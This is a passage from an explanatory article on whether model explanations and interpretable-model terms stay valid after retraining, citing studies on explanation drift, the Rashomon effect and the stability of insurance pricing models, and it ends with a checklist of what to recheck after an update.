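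Post hoc explanations also lose some accuracy when the model changes. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) studied a system that flags unusual card transactions. Ozechi took the five inputs that an old model's explanation ranked highest, replaced them with typical values, and measured how far a newer model's score moved. The score moved 72% to 77% as far as when the five inputs came from a fresh explanation, and about 15 times as far as when they were chosen at random. The shortfall did not grow over four successive periods. The study used only one dataset and one type of detector, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but they support Ozechi's advice to generate new explanations after every update.

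### Equally accurate models with different terms

Anyone can read a transparent model again after retraining, but Rudin warns that the new model may be equally accurate and completely different. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO) and found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed the same on test data. In *InstaSHAP* (2025), five additive models of the same hospital data were all between 90.6% and 91.5% accurate, but their curves varied.

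In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) measured the effect on ten datasets. They trained each type of model 50 times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and compared which inputs the models used. Decision trees varied most and linear models least, though the linear models were also the least accurate. This comparison makes some linear models look more stable than they are, because ordinary linear regression gives nearly every input some weight, so the list of inputs can stay the same while the weights change.

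Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, compare the terms themselves. They trained car insurance models on part of a dataset, added the rest and retrained from scratch. Their measure of change is

D = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ [new fⱼ(xᵢ) − old fⱼ(xᵢ)]²

where n is the number of policyholders and fⱼ(xᵢ) is what term j contributes to the prediction for policyholder i. Suppose retraining raises one driver's vehicle-age term by 0.1 and lowers the region term by 0.1. The driver's price stays the same, but the two changes add 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 to the sum. Someone who compared only prices would not know that the reasons for them had changed.

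On Belgian data, linear models changed least and additive models with smooth curves changed most. The explainable boosting machine was in between, and predicted better than either. Many of its terms contributed to the change, and most of the unstable terms for pairs of inputs existed only before or only after the update. Some of the largest shifts in the curves were where data was sparse, such as for very old vehicles. A bank might therefore expect the terms that affect small groups of applicants to be among the least stable.

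Côté and Côté also tried starting from the old model's predictions and training the new model only on the old model's errors. This halved the instability of the explainable boosting machine in eight of nine tests, and in most cases changed its accuracy by less than 1%. But this method could undo a correction for bias. If the bank had set the term for area N to zero in the old model, its errors on past loans would include the missing penalty, and the new model could relearn it.

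Transparent models have an advantage after an update because engineers can calculate exactly how much each term changed. Côté and Côté could not do this for XGBoost, the opaque model in their comparison, so they compared its predictions instead.

### What to recheck after an update

After retraining or fine-tuning a model, or changing its prompt, a maintainer who relies on an earlier inspection would have to:

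- Repeat the outcome tests, both by group and on matched cases, even if the model's internals look the same as before.
- Test any edit to the activations on the prompts now in use. The overall acceptance rate needs checking as well as the gap between groups, and a random edit of the same size would show whether the chosen directions still matter. If they don't, someone has to derive new ones.
- Measure how well an old autoencoder reconstructs the new model's activations, then reread the features whose activity or influence has changed most.
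- Replace saved post hoc explanations with new ones. If the bank monitors attributions for drift, it also needs a new baseline, or it may mistake a change in the model for a change in its applicants.
- Plot a transparent model's old and new curves together, starting with terms that have appeared or disappeared and with ranges that contain few people. Manual edits may need repeating.
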